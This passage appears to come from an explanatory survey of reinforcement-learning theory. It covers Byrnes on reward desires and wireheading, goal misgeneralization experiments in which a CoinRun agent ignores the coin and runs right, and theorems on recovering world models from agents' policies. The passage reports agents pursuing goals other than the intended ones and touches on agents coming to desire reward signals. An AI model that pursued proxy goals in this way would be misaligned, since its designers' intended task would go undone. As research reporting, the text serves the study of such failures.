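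Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* extends a version of the argument to agents that plan. Such an agent can't consult the true reward function about an imagined future, so it relies on learned estimates of reward. Byrnes compares it to a planner with desires, plus a simple-minded demon that edits the desires whenever the reward is a surprise. Together they maximise reward, but the planner pursues whatever the demon has made desirable, such as sweets or friendship. Once the planner can predict the reward from sweets, the demon stops making edits, so a planner that later learns about reward signals in the brain doesn't automatically come to desire them. Byrnes does expect a weak desire for reward itself to develop in some cases.

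### The agent that ignored the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed experimentally that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

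In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" produced the same rewards, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, with the learner in the position of the observer who has to infer the goal. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

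Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than a policy that treated it as invisible. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent collected the coin 55.50% of the time. A standard agent did so 3.63 percentage points more often, and that small gain may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

This also happens with goals other than locations. In a maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, agents got a reward for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agents collected them all before opening the remaining chests.

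"Go right" might be just a habit of moving in one direction rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires the test behaviour to fit a model of reward-seeking agents better than a model of arbitrary policies, but they calculated this fit only for a simple grid. They also found that the part of the CoinRun agent that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimates value had learned to favour a location. An observer might therefore infer a different goal from each part.

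*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that training tends to find the simplest goal that works, because a simpler goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters, so training can reach it in more ways. This is plausible for CoinRun, but the paper reports no experiment testing it, and the discussion switches between simple goals and simple policies.

A defender of reward can fairly say that the coin reward stated the task correctly and that the problem was the training levels. A goal-conditioned agent trained on the same levels with the instruction "get the coin" could make the same mistake. But the experiment does undermine describing the trained agent by its training reward. An observer who did so would have predicted that the agent would look for the coin, and only new levels could show that this was wrong.

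### What competence reveals about knowledge

Behaviour can also reveal what an agent knows. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from an environment and a policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers the third case, deriving the environment from a policy and its goals.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, that every state is reachable from every other and that the agent observes the state fully. The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy. Its goals are temporal formulas that may require up to n steps in sequence, or offer a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Under these conditions, an observer who can give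 the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a jump succeeds one time in ten, and the agent must use its first action to bet on whether 50 jumps will include at most k successes or more than k. With k = 4, "more" is the better bet, because the chance of at most 4 successes is 43%. With k = 5, the chance of at most 5 successes is 62%, so a good agent switches to "at most". An observer can infer from the switch that the success rate is about 5 in 50.

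For P = 0.5, n = 51 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.1. For an agent half as successful as the best possible one, it is about 0.14, so even a mediocre agent must encode a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long goals. But the agent may know almost nothing about rare events. For P = 0.01 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state needn't encode any transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

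In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to environments that are random or that the agent can't fully observe. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy contains information about the transition probabilities, which an outsider can extract with the right queries. These results don't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

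An agent with a single reward function gives much less away. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who knows the reward but starts out knowing nothing about the environment, so that all transition probabilities are equally plausible. The agent observes the state fully, has no memory, never randomises and is optimal for a reward that depends on states and isn't constant. Learning its policy then gives the observer exactly

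$$n\log_2 m$$

bits of information, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions.

The proof depends on a symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is. Each of the mⁿ possible policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. Finding out which policy is optimal reduces the number of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ. This holds with or without discounting, apart from a minor exception for one-step tasks, and it doesn't matter which states bring reward.

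For 20 states and 5 actions, the result is about 46 bits, although the environment has 1,900 free transition probabilities. Writing down the policy takes exactly the same number of bits, so under these assumptions the whole policy is information about the environment. This depends on what the observer knows at the start, since someone who already knows how the corridor works learns nothing about it from watching an agent walk to cell 5.

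The difference from Richens and colleagues' result comes mainly from the number of objectives. An agent that can pursue many goals has to work out many things about its environment, while an agent with one reward only has to work out the best action in each state. A reward-maximising agent that accepted many reward functions as inputs could also reveal more about its environment. Richens and colleagues expect that sets of tasks other than their temporal goals would also be enough to recover the environment.
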